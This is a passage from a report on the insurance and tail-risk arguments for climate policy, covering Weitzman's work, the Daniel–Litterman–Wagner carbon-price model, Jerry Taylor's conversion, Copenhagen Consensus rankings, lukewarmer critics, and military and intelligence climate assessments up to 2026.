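The evidence is unusually clear that the tail argument reached the second level of influence here. Officials included the 95th-percentile value because they worried about unlikely disasters, and the EPA's 2023 formula allowed for risk. There is no evidence that either changed a decision, and neither survived the change of government in 2025.

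## The insurance argument for a carbon price, 2011 to 2019

While US officials looked for an average they could defend, Weitzman was trying to explain to non-specialists why climate policy should not start from the average. In his 2011 article, he wrote that the main purpose of limiting greenhouse gases was "effectively to buy insurance against catastrophic global warming". He imagined a homeowner with two advisers. One thinks fire insurance is a waste because few houses of that kind burn down, and the other recommends full cover. Weitzman argued that even if both seem equally credible, the owner should not flip a coin, because wrongly following the first adviser is much worse than wrongly following the second.

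### Climate Shock

Weitzman developed the comparison for general readers in *Climate Shock* (2015), written with Gernot Wagner, then an economist at the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group. They used an International Energy Agency scenario in which greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of about 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Wagner and Weitzman's *New Climate-Economic Thinking* puts the chance of at least 6°C of eventual warming in that scenario at more than 10%. Insurance Journal (2015) reports the book's figure as 11% and quotes its point that people insure against house fires and car crashes even though these are "almost always much less likely than 10 percent".

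The scenario was close to what many economists recommended. Weitzman had noted in 2011 that the gradual emissions cuts in standard cost-benefit studies typically let carbon dioxide alone approach 700 parts per million.

The book's 11% estimate does not depend on a fat tail. Warming rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so at 700 parts per million it is ln(700/280)/ln 2, or about 1.32, times climate sensitivity. Warming of 6°C therefore requires a sensitivity of about 4.5°C. Weitzman's fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves from 2011 both gave a 15% chance of exceeding that sensitivity, a little above the book's estimate. The book's best-known number was easier to defend than the dismal theorem because it relied only on the upper part of the range that most climate scientists accepted.

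In a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the reviewer objected to the inputs, citing studies of observed warming that had found a lower climate sensitivity. He or she also questioned the urgency, since carbon dioxide was at 400 parts per million and rising by about 2 a year, and at that rate would not reach 700 by itself until 2165. Wagner and Weitzman counted other gases too and expected 700 by 2100, but the reviewer asked why governments could not wait 10 or 20 years and learn more.

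Weitzman argued in 2011 that waiting makes sense for a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, which soon leaves the air, because a government that gets bad news can still cut emissions in time. Carbon dioxide stays far longer. If it peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. This persistence is a good reason not to wait for proof of disaster, but it doesn't establish the cost of waiting ten years.

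### Where the comparison fails

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-300 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, and the insurer charges $1,400. The owner loses $400 a year on average but may still be wise to buy the insurance, because it pays out when they would otherwise be ruined. Strictly, the insurance argument is about the extra $400 that people will pay beyond the expected loss. Climate change is comparable in two respects, since the possible loss is too large to bear and the spending can be sensible even if the disaster never happens.

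Cutting emissions makes a climate disaster less likely but pays nothing if one happens anyway, so it is more like rewiring an old house than insuring it against fire. Rewiring can save the house, which insurance cannot, but it leaves some risk of fire.

An insurer can also rebuild one house because thousands of other customers paid premiums and had no fire. Nobody can pool the risk of a climate catastrophe this way, because it would hit most of the customers at once. In Weitzman's phrase, people cannot "short the planet", meaning make a bet that pays out if the world does badly. So there is no market premium for a government to accept or refuse, and economists must calculate one from their own assumptions about the tail.

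Climate insurance also differs from home insurance in who gets the protection. A homeowner's policy protects the homeowner, but a country that cuts emissions bears the cost and shares the benefit with the whole world, which gives every country a reason to leave the cuts to others. Wagner and Weitzman discuss this free-rider problem in *911*, the opening chapter of their Princeton University Press book. Most of the beneficiaries have not been born, so a voter can agree that the planet needs insurance and still not want to pay for it.

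### Carbon as a bad investment

In *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman gave only a lower bound of $40 a ton, roughly the official US value at the time. Wagner then worked on a higher figure with Kent Daniel, a finance professor at Columbia, and Robert Litterman, a former head of risk management at the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

In *Declining CO2 price paths*, Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019) borrowed a method from finance. Shares earn more than bonds on average, but investors still buy bonds because bonds hold their value when the economy does badly. The gap between the two returns indicates how much people will pay to avoid risk. The paper treated carbon dioxide in the air as an asset that loses money, and loses most when people can least afford it.

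The usual formula for welfare, in which η covers attitudes to both risk and time, gave them a carbon price of almost zero once they raised η to match investors' caution. They instead used a formula by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, which separates the two attitudes:

U = [(1 − β)·c^ρ + β·(E[V^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

U is welfare from today onwards, c is today's consumption, V is welfare from the next period onwards, E is the average over possible futures, and β is the weight on the future. Risk aversion is 1 − α, while ρ describes how readily people trade consumption now for consumption later. If α equals ρ, the formula reduces to the usual one. Someone with a risk aversion of 10 would accept a guaranteed $54,000 or so in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, while someone with a risk aversion of 2 would want about $66,700. With the new formula, an economist can raise risk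 aversion to 10 without changing the discount rate on a safe investment much.

In the model, society chooses how much to cut emissions at six dates between 2015 and 2300. Between dates it learns, with even odds, that the climate is either more or less fragile than it had thought. Warming can also trigger a tipping point whose damage is permanent. The resulting carbon price starts high, usually rises briefly, and then declines over centuries. It declines because early cuts protect against the chance that warming proves worse than expected, and this protection loses value as the uncertainty shrinks. Better technology also makes later cuts cheaper. In DICE, by contrast, the price starts low and rises.

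Litterman explained the difference to Clement (2019), in *Robert Litterman interview*, with the example of driving towards a cliff. A driver who knows where the edge is can brake gently, but one in fog should brake hard. He put the price at about $120 a ton, or a little over $1 on a gallon of petrol. Wagner (2020), in *The True Price of Carbon*, wrote that "no matter how hard we tried", the three could not get it below $100.

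They also estimated the cost of delay. If the world made no emissions cuts for the first five years, compensating people for the lost welfare would take 11% more consumption in each of those years, or about $24 trillion in total. For a ten-year delay, it would take 23% more consumption a year, or about $100 trillion in total. If the model is right, these estimates directly answer the Cato reviewer.

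The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions about catastrophe. The standard version sets 6°C as the temperature that matters for a global tipping point, a choice that Daniel and colleagues called "at best unduly conservative" and "at worst arbitrary". They also wrote that no single price path is correct, which is hard to reconcile with a firm minimum of $100. The climate is the only source of uncertainty in the model, so the worst futures are always the ones with the most climate damage. The model therefore leaves out the case that worried the EPA's analysts, in which a tonne of emissions does the most harm in a richer world.

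Other economists disputed the declining path. In *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen argued that the price should grow with the economy because damage grows in proportion to it, and that resolving uncertainty only slows the rise. Their objection concerns whether the price should rise or fall and does not settle how high it should start. A Cato Institute article questioned whose caution the financial data measure, since wealthy investors may not have the same risk aversion as the world's poor.

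In a later asset-pricing model, presented in *Using financial logic to price carbon emissions* (2024), Bauer and Wagner report a carbon price below $200, more than four times the DICE figure of about $50, and an optimal warming of 1.5 to 1.8°C. If the model's assumptions are accepted, the Paris limits pass the cost-benefit test that economists had said they failed.

### Jerry Taylor changes his mind

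Litterman's argument had its best-documented success with Jerry Taylor, years before the model appeared. Taylor spent 23 years at the Cato Institute, where he argued that warming would probably be modest and that cutting emissions would cost more than it was worth. He told Roberts (2015), in *The arguments that convinced a libertarian to support aggressive action on climate*, that several things had weakened this view. The scientific evidence kept getting stronger. The law professor Jonathan Adler persuaded him that a libertarian cannot excuse harm to other people's property on the grounds that the polluter gains more than the victims lose. He was also troubled by Weitzman's work on the tail.

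Then Litterman visited Taylor's office. He argued that investors pay a great deal to avoid a *nondiversifiable* risk, which they cannot reduce by spreading their money because it hits everything at once. Even if the sceptical scientists were right about the likeliest amount of warming, Taylor recalled, "it's not the most likely outcome that counts here". When Litterman left, Taylor told Skibell (2017) in *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action*, "I realized that my position was in shambles." Taylor left Cato, which he said had no room for such arguments, and founded the Niskanen Center, a think tank that promoted a carbon tax to conservatives.

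In a later essay for The Bulwark, *What Changed My Mind About Climate Change?*, Taylor distinguished risk management from the precautionary principle. A risk manager counts good surprises as well as bad ones, and Taylor thought the balance favoured climate action only because the bad surprises are larger and harder to reverse. He admitted that investors have far more data about markets than anyone has about extreme warming, but saw the lack of data as another reason to cut emissions.

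The account of Taylor's conversion is his own, and the free-market writer Bradley (2019) called the conversion "fake". But Taylor told the story consistently over four years, and he lost his place at Cato because of the conversion. His account of the economics is less reliable. He said that the rebuttals to Weitzman were "just shredded" and that economists had surrendered, whereas Millner judged some of the objections successful and Weitzman agreed with much of Millner's review. Litterman's argument required only that a very bad outcome was possible and that nobody could hedge against it, so it did not depend on Weitzman's theorem.

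When Taylor addressed other conservatives, he offered risk management as a second reason for a carbon tax. The summary of *The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax* (Taylor 2015) begins with the claim that conservatives had no realistic way to get rid of costly climate regulations. He proposed a tax in exchange for ending the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases.

### From the boardroom to the ballot

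Business leaders appealed to the tail more directly. In 2014 the Risky Business project, led by the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, the former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and the investor Tom Steyer, estimated the costs of warming to regions of the United States. It published one-in-20 outcomes alongside the likely ones, as a company might list its exposures. The project did not prescribe a policy, though Paulson separately called for a carbon tax.

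The Climate Leadership Council, whose best-known founders were the former Republican secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz, proposed a carbon price in 2017. Its plan would initially tax carbon dioxide at $40 a ton, return the money to households in equal payments, and repeal many of the EPA's climate rules. The founders used the insurance argument explicitly. They conceded that people might question how much of the warming was man-made, but argued that the risks were large enough to insure against. This let them appeal to conservatives who had not accepted the science.

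But tail risk, though a reason for having a tax, had no visible effect on its size. The $40 rate was about the official central value, an average that included no premium for risk. Litterman sat on the Council's board while his model gave a price three times as high.

By 2019 the Council's founding members included ExxonMobil, Shell, General Motors and the World Wildlife Fund, and Litterman told Clement that this was "pretty much everyone". He also expected about 70% of people to gain from the payments. But the plan lacked support from the elected Republicans whose votes it needed. Taylor thought that 40 to 50 Republicans in the House and perhaps ten in the Senate privately wanted climate action but feared losing their seats in party primaries, as Bob Inglis of South Carolina lost his in 2010 after backing a carbon tax. An argument about risk to the planet does little to ease that fear. Congress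 did not pass a carbon price and has not passed one since.

Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon price twice. In 2016, about 59% voted against a tax that would have started at $15 a ton and paid for cuts in other taxes. Some environmental and labour groups opposed it because they wanted the money spent on clean energy and poorer communities. A 2018 proposal for a fee, also starting at $15, would have paid for such projects. Oil companies spent more than $30 million against it, and about 57% of voters said no. Both prices were less than a sixth of the minimum that Wagner and his colleagues found, and much of the argument was about who would get the money, which the insurance comparison doesn't address. The state's legislature capped emissions in 2021 instead, and voters chose to keep that law in 2024.

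### The likely outcome is bad enough

Wagner later relied less on tail risk. In Insurance Journal's *It's Right to Worry About Nightmare Climate Scenarios* (2021), he still defended Weitzman's concern with the unknown, but wrote that rising average temperatures alone should have made the world cut emissions decades ago. An article in Energy Bulletin makes the same case using a new assessment of climate sensitivity, which narrowed the likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.6–3.9°C. The new range left little hope of very low warming, so the case for cutting emissions no longer had to rest on unlikely disasters.

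The new range also weakens the most quoted claim in *Climate Shock*. A 6°C rise at 700 parts per million requires a climate sensitivity of about 4.5°C, which was the top of the old likely range and is well above the new one, though the assessment's more cautious version of the new range was wider. Better evidence had made the expected harm look worse and the extreme harm less probable, so an advocate who had relied only on the tail would have had to explain why the case for action was still as strong.

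The insurance argument changed Taylor's mind and gave Republican elders a reason to propose a carbon tax. It did not change any official number or decision, so it reached only the first level on this report's scale of influence.

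## Cost-benefit critics, from the Copenhagen Consensus to 2026

The insurance argument persuaded Taylor but left many economists and commentators unconvinced. Most of them accepted that people were warming the planet, but they doubted that deep emissions cuts were a good use of money, and some thought that reasoning from the tail could justify spending on almost anything. The best organised of these critics was Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who directed the Danish Environmental Assessment Institute. The institute set up the Copenhagen Consensus to compare climate policy with other ways of doing good, as the economist Jeffrey Sachs recounts in *Seeking a global solution*.

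### Ranking uses of a fixed budget

The Copenhagen Consensus gave eight economists an imaginary budget and asked how to spend it. Specialists estimated the costs and benefits of various proposals, and other specialists criticised the estimates. Each economist then ranked the proposals, mainly by benefit per dollar, and the final ranking was the median of the eight. A proposal whose benefits exceeded its costs could still get no money if others ranked higher.

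In 2004, the Copenhagen Consensus panel ranked 17 proposals for spending a $50 billion budget. It put HIV/AIDS control first, at $27 billion, followed by nutritional supplements, freer trade and malaria control. Climate policies took the last three places, in this order: a carbon tax set by cost-benefit analysis, the Kyoto Protocol and a "value-at-risk" carbon tax. The Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus Priority Proposals* shows that the panel rated all three "bad", because it thought their costs would probably exceed their benefits.

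The lowest-ranked policy was designed around the tail. William Cline, who wrote the climate chapter in Lomborg's *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2004), adapted a method banks use to estimate the most they could lose in all but the worst few per cent of cases. One study estimated a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 9.3°C, so Cline designed a tax for a world with that sensitivity instead of his model's usual 2.9°C. He noted that slower warming would soften the damage, because at the higher sensitivity the planet takes about 210 years to reach the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide, compared with about 50 years at the lower one.

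The panel did not mention tail risk in its explanation. It objected to abrupt cuts as needlessly expensive and was interested in a tax that would start low and rise. Cline had calculated benefits of $2.10 per dollar for the cost-benefit tax and $1.77 for Kyoto, but the panel probably did not accept his figures because he had set pure time preference at zero. The economist John Quiggin complained in *Copenhagen review* that Lomborg had chosen two vigorous opponents of Kyoto to criticise Cline's paper. He added that the panellist Thomas Schelling had been the first to argue that climate money would do more good as aid.

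The 2008 panel had $75 billion to spend over four years and ranked 30 proposals. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008), the money ran out at number 13, tuberculosis treatment. Research into low-carbon energy ranked 14th, research combined with emissions cuts ranked 29th, and emissions cuts alone ranked last.

Lomborg concluded from this that the world should fund energy research instead of emissions cuts. In Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently*, he wrote that spending $800 billion on cuts over a century would lower temperatures by only 0.2°C and return only $685 billion. In 2009 he asked another panel to rank climate policies only, and it put research on whitening clouds over the sea first and energy research second, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Results* page. Carbon taxes did worst. Writing for the IMF (2009), Lomborg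 called for $100 billion a year of public money for energy research, about 50 times what governments were spending.

### What a tail does to the ranking

The $685 billion figure came from *The Challenge of Global Warming* (Yohe, Tol and colleagues, 2008), the paper given to the 2008 panel. It was the least favourable of several results. Each row below is for $800 billion of spending in present value.

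| How the money is spent | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts in rich countries, with the same share of output spent each year | $685 billion | 0.9 |
| Energy research, then the same kind of cuts | $1,717 billion | 2.1 |
| As above, plus bed nets and rehydration treatment | $2,129 billion | 2.7 |
| Cuts in all countries, timed to cost least | $2,676 billion | 3.3 |
| As above, with climate sensitivity uncertain | $5,483 billion | 6.9 |

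The last row shows the effect of uncertainty. In the other rows, Yohe and colleagues fixed climate sensitivity at 3°C. For the last one, they used eight values from 0.5 to 7.5°C, with a 1.4% chance of the highest. The probability-weighted average is still almost exactly 3°C, so expected warming hardly changed, yet the benefit doubled. Damage grows faster than temperature, so the high values raise expected damage more than the low values reduce it. This result doesn't depend on a fat tail, since the values stop at 7.5°C and come from a log-normal curve.

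The discount rate was not the reason either, since Yohe and colleagues used a conventional 5%, falling to 4%. They doubted that governments could commit later generations to the cheapest timing, but still concluded that the true benefit-cost ratio for a mix of research, emissions cuts and health measures was "easily above 5". Yohe accused Lomborg in the Guardian of misrepresenting his findings (the exchange is listed under *Articles* on Lomborg's website). In September 2008 the two ended the dispute with a joint article, *It's not about us*, in which they warned against guessing at other people's motives.

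Even a ratio of 6.9 might not have moved climate policy far up the list. Yohe and colleagues valued the health gains from $1 billion of bed nets and rehydration treatment at $409 billion. A panel that ranks by benefit per dollar will fund the health programs first, and it would be right to if the choice were really between the two.

The method is less suitable for preventing a catastrophe. Each bed net bought from a $75 billion budget protects a family, but a small cut in emissions hardly changes the chance of losing an ice sheet. Yohe and colleagues admitted that their preferred mix would reduce warming by 2100 only from about 3.5°C to slightly under 3°C. Insuring against the tail would have required a much larger budget, which the rules did not allow.

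### The lukewarmers

Other critics, known as *lukewarmers*, accept that people are warming the planet but expect the warming to stay near the low end of the scientific range. The columnist Ross Douthat, who counted himself among them, conceded that lukewarmers can be tempted to pick the evidence that suits them. Oren Cass of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that one could say the same of any position.

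Their best evidence came from Nic Lewis, an independent British researcher, and Judith Curry, an American climatologist, who estimated climate sensitivity from past warming. Between the late nineteenth century and the decade to 2016, the planet warmed by about 0.8°C. Greenhouse gases and other influences had added about 2.5 watts of heating per square metre, of which about 0.5 was still going into the oceans and other stores of heat. The remaining 2 watts therefore produced the 0.8°C of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.8 watts, which in the same proportion would produce about 1.5°C (0.8 × 3.8/2). In 2018 Lewis and Curry published 1.5°C as their median estimate, with only a 5% chance of more than 2.45°C.

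If they are right, the tail mostly disappears. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, a climate sensitivity of 2.45°C produces about 3.2°C of warming, whereas Wagner and Weitzman estimated a more than 10% chance of 6°C. This is a stronger reply to the insurance argument than saying that disaster is unlikely, because it addresses how unlikely disaster is.

The weak point is the assumption that the oceans will keep warming in the same pattern. So far the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed slowly, which has helped preserve low clouds that reflect sunlight. Many climate scientists expect that to change, and then each extra watt of heating would cause more warming. In 2021 the IPCC combined the historical record with evidence from past climates and from the physics of clouds. It put the likely range for climate sensitivity at 2.5 to 4°C and the very likely range at 2 to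 5°C, and Lewis and Curry's median falls below both. Lewis reanalysed the combined evidence in 2022 and got about 2.2°C, still low but well above his earlier figure.

The IPCC's new range ruled out most of the low climate sensitivities that lukewarmers hoped for, but it leaves a roughly 5% to 17% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. At 4.5°C, a concentration of 700 parts per million would eventually cause 6°C of warming.

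### Objections to reasoning from the tail

A critic can accept these numbers and still reject the argument built on them. Nordhaus had objected that Weitzman's reasoning would justify spending trillions to guard against even the most improbable asteroid. Cass extended the point in *How to Worry About Climate Change*, written as the first Trump administration took office. He described a class of "worrying problems", such as pandemics, financial collapse and the failure of antibiotics, that are forecast rather than present, hard to reverse, and able to affect almost everything. He argued that each has some unknowable chance of a nearly unlimited loss, so a fat tail does not make climate change special. He noted that nobody calculates a "social cost of international travel" to allow for pandemics.

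The arithmetic supports him. In one version of Weitzman's formula, people would give up 33% of their consumption to remove a 1-in-200 chance of ruin. Removing three unrelated dangers of that size would take 99%.

The best answer is to drop the claim that climate change is unique and compare dangers by how likely they are and how much a given effort reduces them. Climate change does well on the second test, because Weitzman at least estimated how much a lower ceiling on greenhouse gases would reduce the chance of extreme warming. Few other catastrophes have even a rough estimate of how much prevention would help. Nordhaus also allowed for a middle case, which he called weak tail dominance, where unlikely outcomes change the best policy considerably but adding ever rarer ones eventually makes little difference. The doubling in the 2008 calculation seems to fit this case. Advocates who claim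 only weak tail dominance do not have to defend spending everything on preventing asteroid strikes.

Cass also argued that even serious warming would be affordable. Of the three models the US government used, he cited the one that projected the highest costs, in which 3.8°C of warming would leave the world about 6.5 times richer in 2100 than in 2015, instead of 6.7 times. But the standard damage formula makes almost any amount of warming look tolerable, so it is poor evidence that 4°C would be. Weitzman had calculated that with 2% annual growth and 10°C of warming in two centuries, the formula leaves the world 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to growth slowing from 2% to 1.9%.

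Cass's argument about speed was stronger. He pointed out that replacing half the world's farming capacity over 50 years would mean replacing 1% a year, and that a pandemic would not allow that much time. But emissions from decades earlier would already have determined much of the damage.

Critics also argue that drastic climate policy has tail risks of its own. Very rapid cuts could cause energy shortages, slow the growth that lifts people out of poverty, or push a government into a reckless attempt to cool the planet artificially. Yohe and colleagues warned that a medium-sized country could attempt such cooling alone, with unintended effects on rainfall. The usual reply is that a government can repeal a bad tax within a year or two but cannot take back carbon dioxide. This is persuasive for modest policies such as the 2008 budget, which came to only about 0.05% of world output a year. It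 is less persuasive for an emergency programme, since repealing it would not undo the harm to children who went hungry because growth stalled.

The complaint that climate policy takes money from other problems looks stronger now than when Cass made it. In 2017 he asked readers to imagine how much progress the world could have made if the attention given to climate change had gone to preventing pandemics. Covid-19 arrived three years later. But he could not show that less effort on climate would mean more on pandemics. In 2025 the US government abandoned most of its climate policy and also dismantled its main foreign aid agency, which had paid for much of the malaria and HIV work that the Copenhagen panels ranked near the top. The trade-off is strongest within aid budgets, because donors count much of their climate finance as aid.

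### When the worst case became the default

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, objected to how much of the research on climate damage used an emissions scenario called RCP8.5. In that scenario, world coal use grows about fivefold by 2100 and warming reaches about 5°C. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". Pielke and his co-author Justin Ritchie argued that this had distorted the field.

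The mistake matters especially for the tail argument because it turns an unlikely outcome into the expected one. In Weitzman's table, the chance of at least 5°C of eventual warming is 52% at 900 parts per million, so someone who assumes very high emissions can predict extreme warming without relying on the tail. Defenders of the scenario replied that actual emissions had tracked it closely up to 2020, that thawing soils could add carbon the other scenarios leave out, and that extreme scenarios are useful for testing models. These are good reasons to run the scenario, but not to call it the default. The IPCC said in 2021 that recent changes in the energy sector had made such high emissions unlikely, and the critics were largely right on this point.

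Pielke makes a similar case against the Stern Review. *Bad Science, Big Consequences* compares the review's forecast of average disaster losses for 2025, more than $500 billion, with an actual total of about $200 billion. Losses have fallen short of the review's forecasts for two decades. These forecasts covered ordinary harm, so their failure doesn't test the review's estimates of extreme outcomes, but it does give readers less reason to trust them.

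### The Energy Department's review

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a review of climate science by five sceptics: Curry, John Christy, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They argued that warming might do less economic harm than commonly believed, and that overly aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also criticised the use of RCP8.5. The EPA cited their review in its draft repeal of the endangerment finding.

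In September, more than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, which accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting published studies. The National Academies concluded that month that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was stronger than in 2009. Courts later rebuked the department over the review.

The EPA removed the scientific sections from the repeal before completing it in February 2026. Three people briefed by the agency said that only the legal arguments remained (Chemnick 2026, *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*). Officials gave no public reason, but relying on a legal argument meant they did not have to defend the review in court. President Trump still called climate change "a giant scam" at the announcement.

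Other governments had already courted the critics. Denmark put Lomborg in charge of its assessment institute in 2002. Australia offered A$4 million in 2015 for a centre based on his methods, but the university that was to host it withdrew after protests. There is little sign that either country based its climate policy on his rankings. Pielke's complaint about scenarios had more influence. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on scientific standards that criticised federal agencies for treating RCP8.5 as likely, which puts his complaint at the second level of influence. The case for low climate sensitivity reached that level only in a draft, for less than seven months. The tail argument did worse with the Copenhagen panels, which ranked emissions cuts last in both 2004 and 2008 even though the argument was in their papers each time.

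## Militaries, central banks and insurers, 2003 to 2026

The Copenhagen panels favoured programmes with a dependable return per dollar. Military planners, insurers and bank supervisors spend much of their time preparing for events that will probably never happen, so they ought to be easier to persuade with a fat-tail argument. Many took up climate change after 2003, but they seldom plan more than a few decades ahead, and most of the extreme warming that worried Weitzman would come later than that.

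### The Pentagon's cold scenario

In 2003 the Pentagon hired Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario-planning firm Global Business Network, to describe a plausible climate threat to national security, according to WBUR's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2004). He and a colleague chose a sudden cooling modelled on one about 8,200 years ago, when Greenland cooled by roughly 3°C, perhaps because an ocean current that carries heat north had collapsed. In *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications*, Schwartz and Randall (2003) imagined a repeat starting in 2010, in which northern Europe cools by up to 3.3°C, drought lasts for most of a decade in important farming regions, and countries fight over food, water and energy.

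They wrote that the scenario was "not the most likely", and that the scientists they had interviewed expected any such change to be smaller and to affect fewer regions. They called the risk "uncertain and quite possibly small", but thought the possible consequences were bad enough to make it a security concern. This was the tail argument without a numerical estimate, made three years before the Stern Review. The steps they proposed included better models, rehearsed responses and research on controlling the climate artificially, but not cutting emissions.

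The scenario also had dates, which made it vivid and easy to discredit. In it, a storm makes The Hague unlivable in 2007, and most of the Arctic's floating summer ice is gone by 2010. Neither happened. Schwartz and Randall had said they wanted to dramatise the danger, not to forecast, but people tend to remember a worst case with a date as a prediction. The report drew a lot of press coverage but seems to have had no effect on military plans or budgets.

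### "Threat multiplier"

A board of retired American generals and admirals, convened by the nonprofit research organisation CNA, called climate change a "threat multiplier" for instability (CNA, 2007), and that phrase did last. They meant that drought, floods and failed harvests would weaken already struggling governments, and that American forces might have to deal with the results.

American strategy in the Cold War centred on preventing a Soviet missile attack, which the report called "the very definition of a low probability/high consequence event". When interviewers asked the board's chairman, the former army chief of staff Gordon Sullivan, to compare that danger with climate change, he said that without action climate change looked more like a high-probability one. The board used mainstream projections for the next 30 to 40 years because new military capabilities take that long to develop.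 "Threat multiplier" is therefore a claim about likely harm. Sullivan's other well-known point, that a commander who waits for certainty will act too late, does not depend on a fat tail either.

The board wanted the Pentagon to include climate change in its strategies, check which bases were at risk, and burn less fuel. It argued that troops who need less fuel are harder to attack. Much of this became routine. The Pentagon's four-yearly strategy review discussed climate change in 2010, and for more than a decade intelligence chiefs included climate or environmental dangers in their annual threat report to Congress. In 2014 the board used stronger words, calling climate change a "catalyst for conflict", as Mogelgaard (2014) reported in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*.

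### Deciding what to avoid

The British Foreign Office commissioned a more thorough attempt to apply the methods of security and insurance to climate change. In *Climate Change: A Risk Assessment* (King, Schrag and colleagues, 2015), a team led by David King, the foreign secretary's climate envoy, complained that people usually ask what is most likely to happen and then how bad it would be. Risk managers instead start with the outcome they cannot accept, then ask how likely it is and how that likelihood changes over time.

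| Outcome to avoid | How likely |
|---|---|
| Heat that could kill a person resting in the shade, in places such as northern India | Yearly chance becomes significant at about 5°C of warming and could exceed 50% at about 7°C |
| Heat that drastically cuts the rice harvest in southern China | Near zero now; about 75% a year at 4 to 5°C, in the worst case |
| The same for maize in the American Midwest | Near zero now; about 25% a year at 4 to 5°C, in the worst case |
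| More than 4°C of warming | About even by 2150 if emissions are medium to high |
| 7°C of warming | Very low by 2100 on the highest emissions path, but more likely than not during the next century |

The last row shows that an outcome in the tail in 2100 can be the expected one some decades later if emissions continue. The highest emissions path was RCP8.5, which the IPCC later judged unlikely. King and colleagues also pointed out that the most dangerous outcomes had been studied least. The summary of the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts mentioned 5°C of warming once and nothing higher.

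European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and some people had argued that the climate deserves at least as strict a standard. The comparison is loose, because a 0.5% chance of failure each year adds up to a 39% chance over a century, and a failed climate, unlike a failed insurer, can't be replaced. Britain's Committee on Climate Change had set a much stricter condition in 2008, a chance of less than 1% of reaching 4°C by 2100.

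Trevor Maynard of the insurance market Lloyd's of London contributed a story about averaging. Three policymakers who can't swim want to wade across a river and ask whether it is ever deeper than they are tall. One model puts the deep water near the west bank, another in the middle and a third near the east bank. Their adviser averages the three models, finds no deep water, and the policymakers drown. Maynard also observed that scientists call a low estimate "conservative" because they want to avoid raising a false alarm, while insurers call a high one conservative because they want to avoid missing a danger.

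The Foreign Office stressed that the assessment was independent and did not represent the government's views. King and colleagues wanted governments to repeat the exercise regularly and send the results to the prime minister or the national security council. They said existing security reviews were a poor substitute because their time horizons were too short. Britain's public risk register covered the next five years and its National Security Risk Assessment the next twenty, but cutting emissions makes little difference to the climate for the first couple of decades. Officials using those documents would never find a reason to cut emissions, however severe the worst-case risks were.

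### Two intelligence assessments

American analysts faced the same limit in 2021, when they produced the first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. Such estimates are the most authoritative American intelligence reports, and the White House's *Prioritizing Climate in Foreign Policy and National Security* (2021) described this one as the consensus of all 18 intelligence bodies. The estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021), covered the period to 2040. The analysts expected more disputes over who should cut emissions and pay for it, more competition in the Arctic, and more instability in 11 vulnerable countries, including Pakistan, Iraq and Haiti. They also saw a growing risk that one country would try to cool the planet on its own.

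The analysts said they did not rely on two minority views, that climate change does not exist and that it is a near-term threat to humanity's existence. Their main text briefly mentions that the risks could become catastrophic above 2°C if the Earth system has tipping points, but the key judgements do not depend on this. An annex lists events that would change those judgements, such as unexpectedly fast melting of the ice sheets or signs that the Atlantic circulation was about to collapse. The analysts thought clear evidence of such a disaster might push countries to stop arguing and act together.

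Another annex acknowledged that economic models leave out tipping points and may greatly understate the risk. The council did not derive a figure from this, but it expected more pressure for rules requiring companies to disclose climate risks.

Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse came closer to what King had asked for. Ministers published it in January 2026 after a freedom of information request, according to *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, a briefing for MPs (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026). The assessment had been due in October 2025, and the prime minister's office reportedly delayed it, according to *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

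The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) describes a "reasonable worst case". Its analysts judged it a "realistic possibility" that coral reefs in South East Asia and the northern forests of Russia and Canada will start to collapse from 2030, and the Amazon and Congo rainforests from 2050. They thought Britain, which imports 40% of its food, was unlikely to be able to keep its people securely fed if collapse led countries to compete for food, unless it made its supply more resilient.

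In British intelligence reports, a "realistic possibility" means a chance of 40% to just under 50%. That is far from a tail risk, although the analysts had low confidence in the dates. Their vocabulary does not describe tail risks very well, because "remote chance" covers everything up to about 5%, including both a 2% chance and one in 32,000.

The method has an advantage over Weitzman's. Analysts give the likelihood of an event and their confidence in that judgement separately, so a minister can see when a probability is little better than a guess. Weitzman combined the two, so uncertainty about the odds made the tail of his distribution fatter.

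The government called the document a tool for planning, "not a prediction". It did not commit ministers to any new spending, and some of the organisations that welcomed it doubted that it would lead to action. MPs were due to debate it in September 2026.

### What armed forces did

Military equipment and buildings last for decades, so concern about severe warming could make a practical difference to procurement. The clearest case is Britain's Ministry of Defence, which in 2021 was preparing equipment and designing its forces for a world 2 to 4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, according to the American intelligence estimate. The top of that range is well above the Paris limits and above most forecasts for the next few decades, but far below Weitzman's 10°C. The estimate does not cover what the ministry would have bought otherwise.

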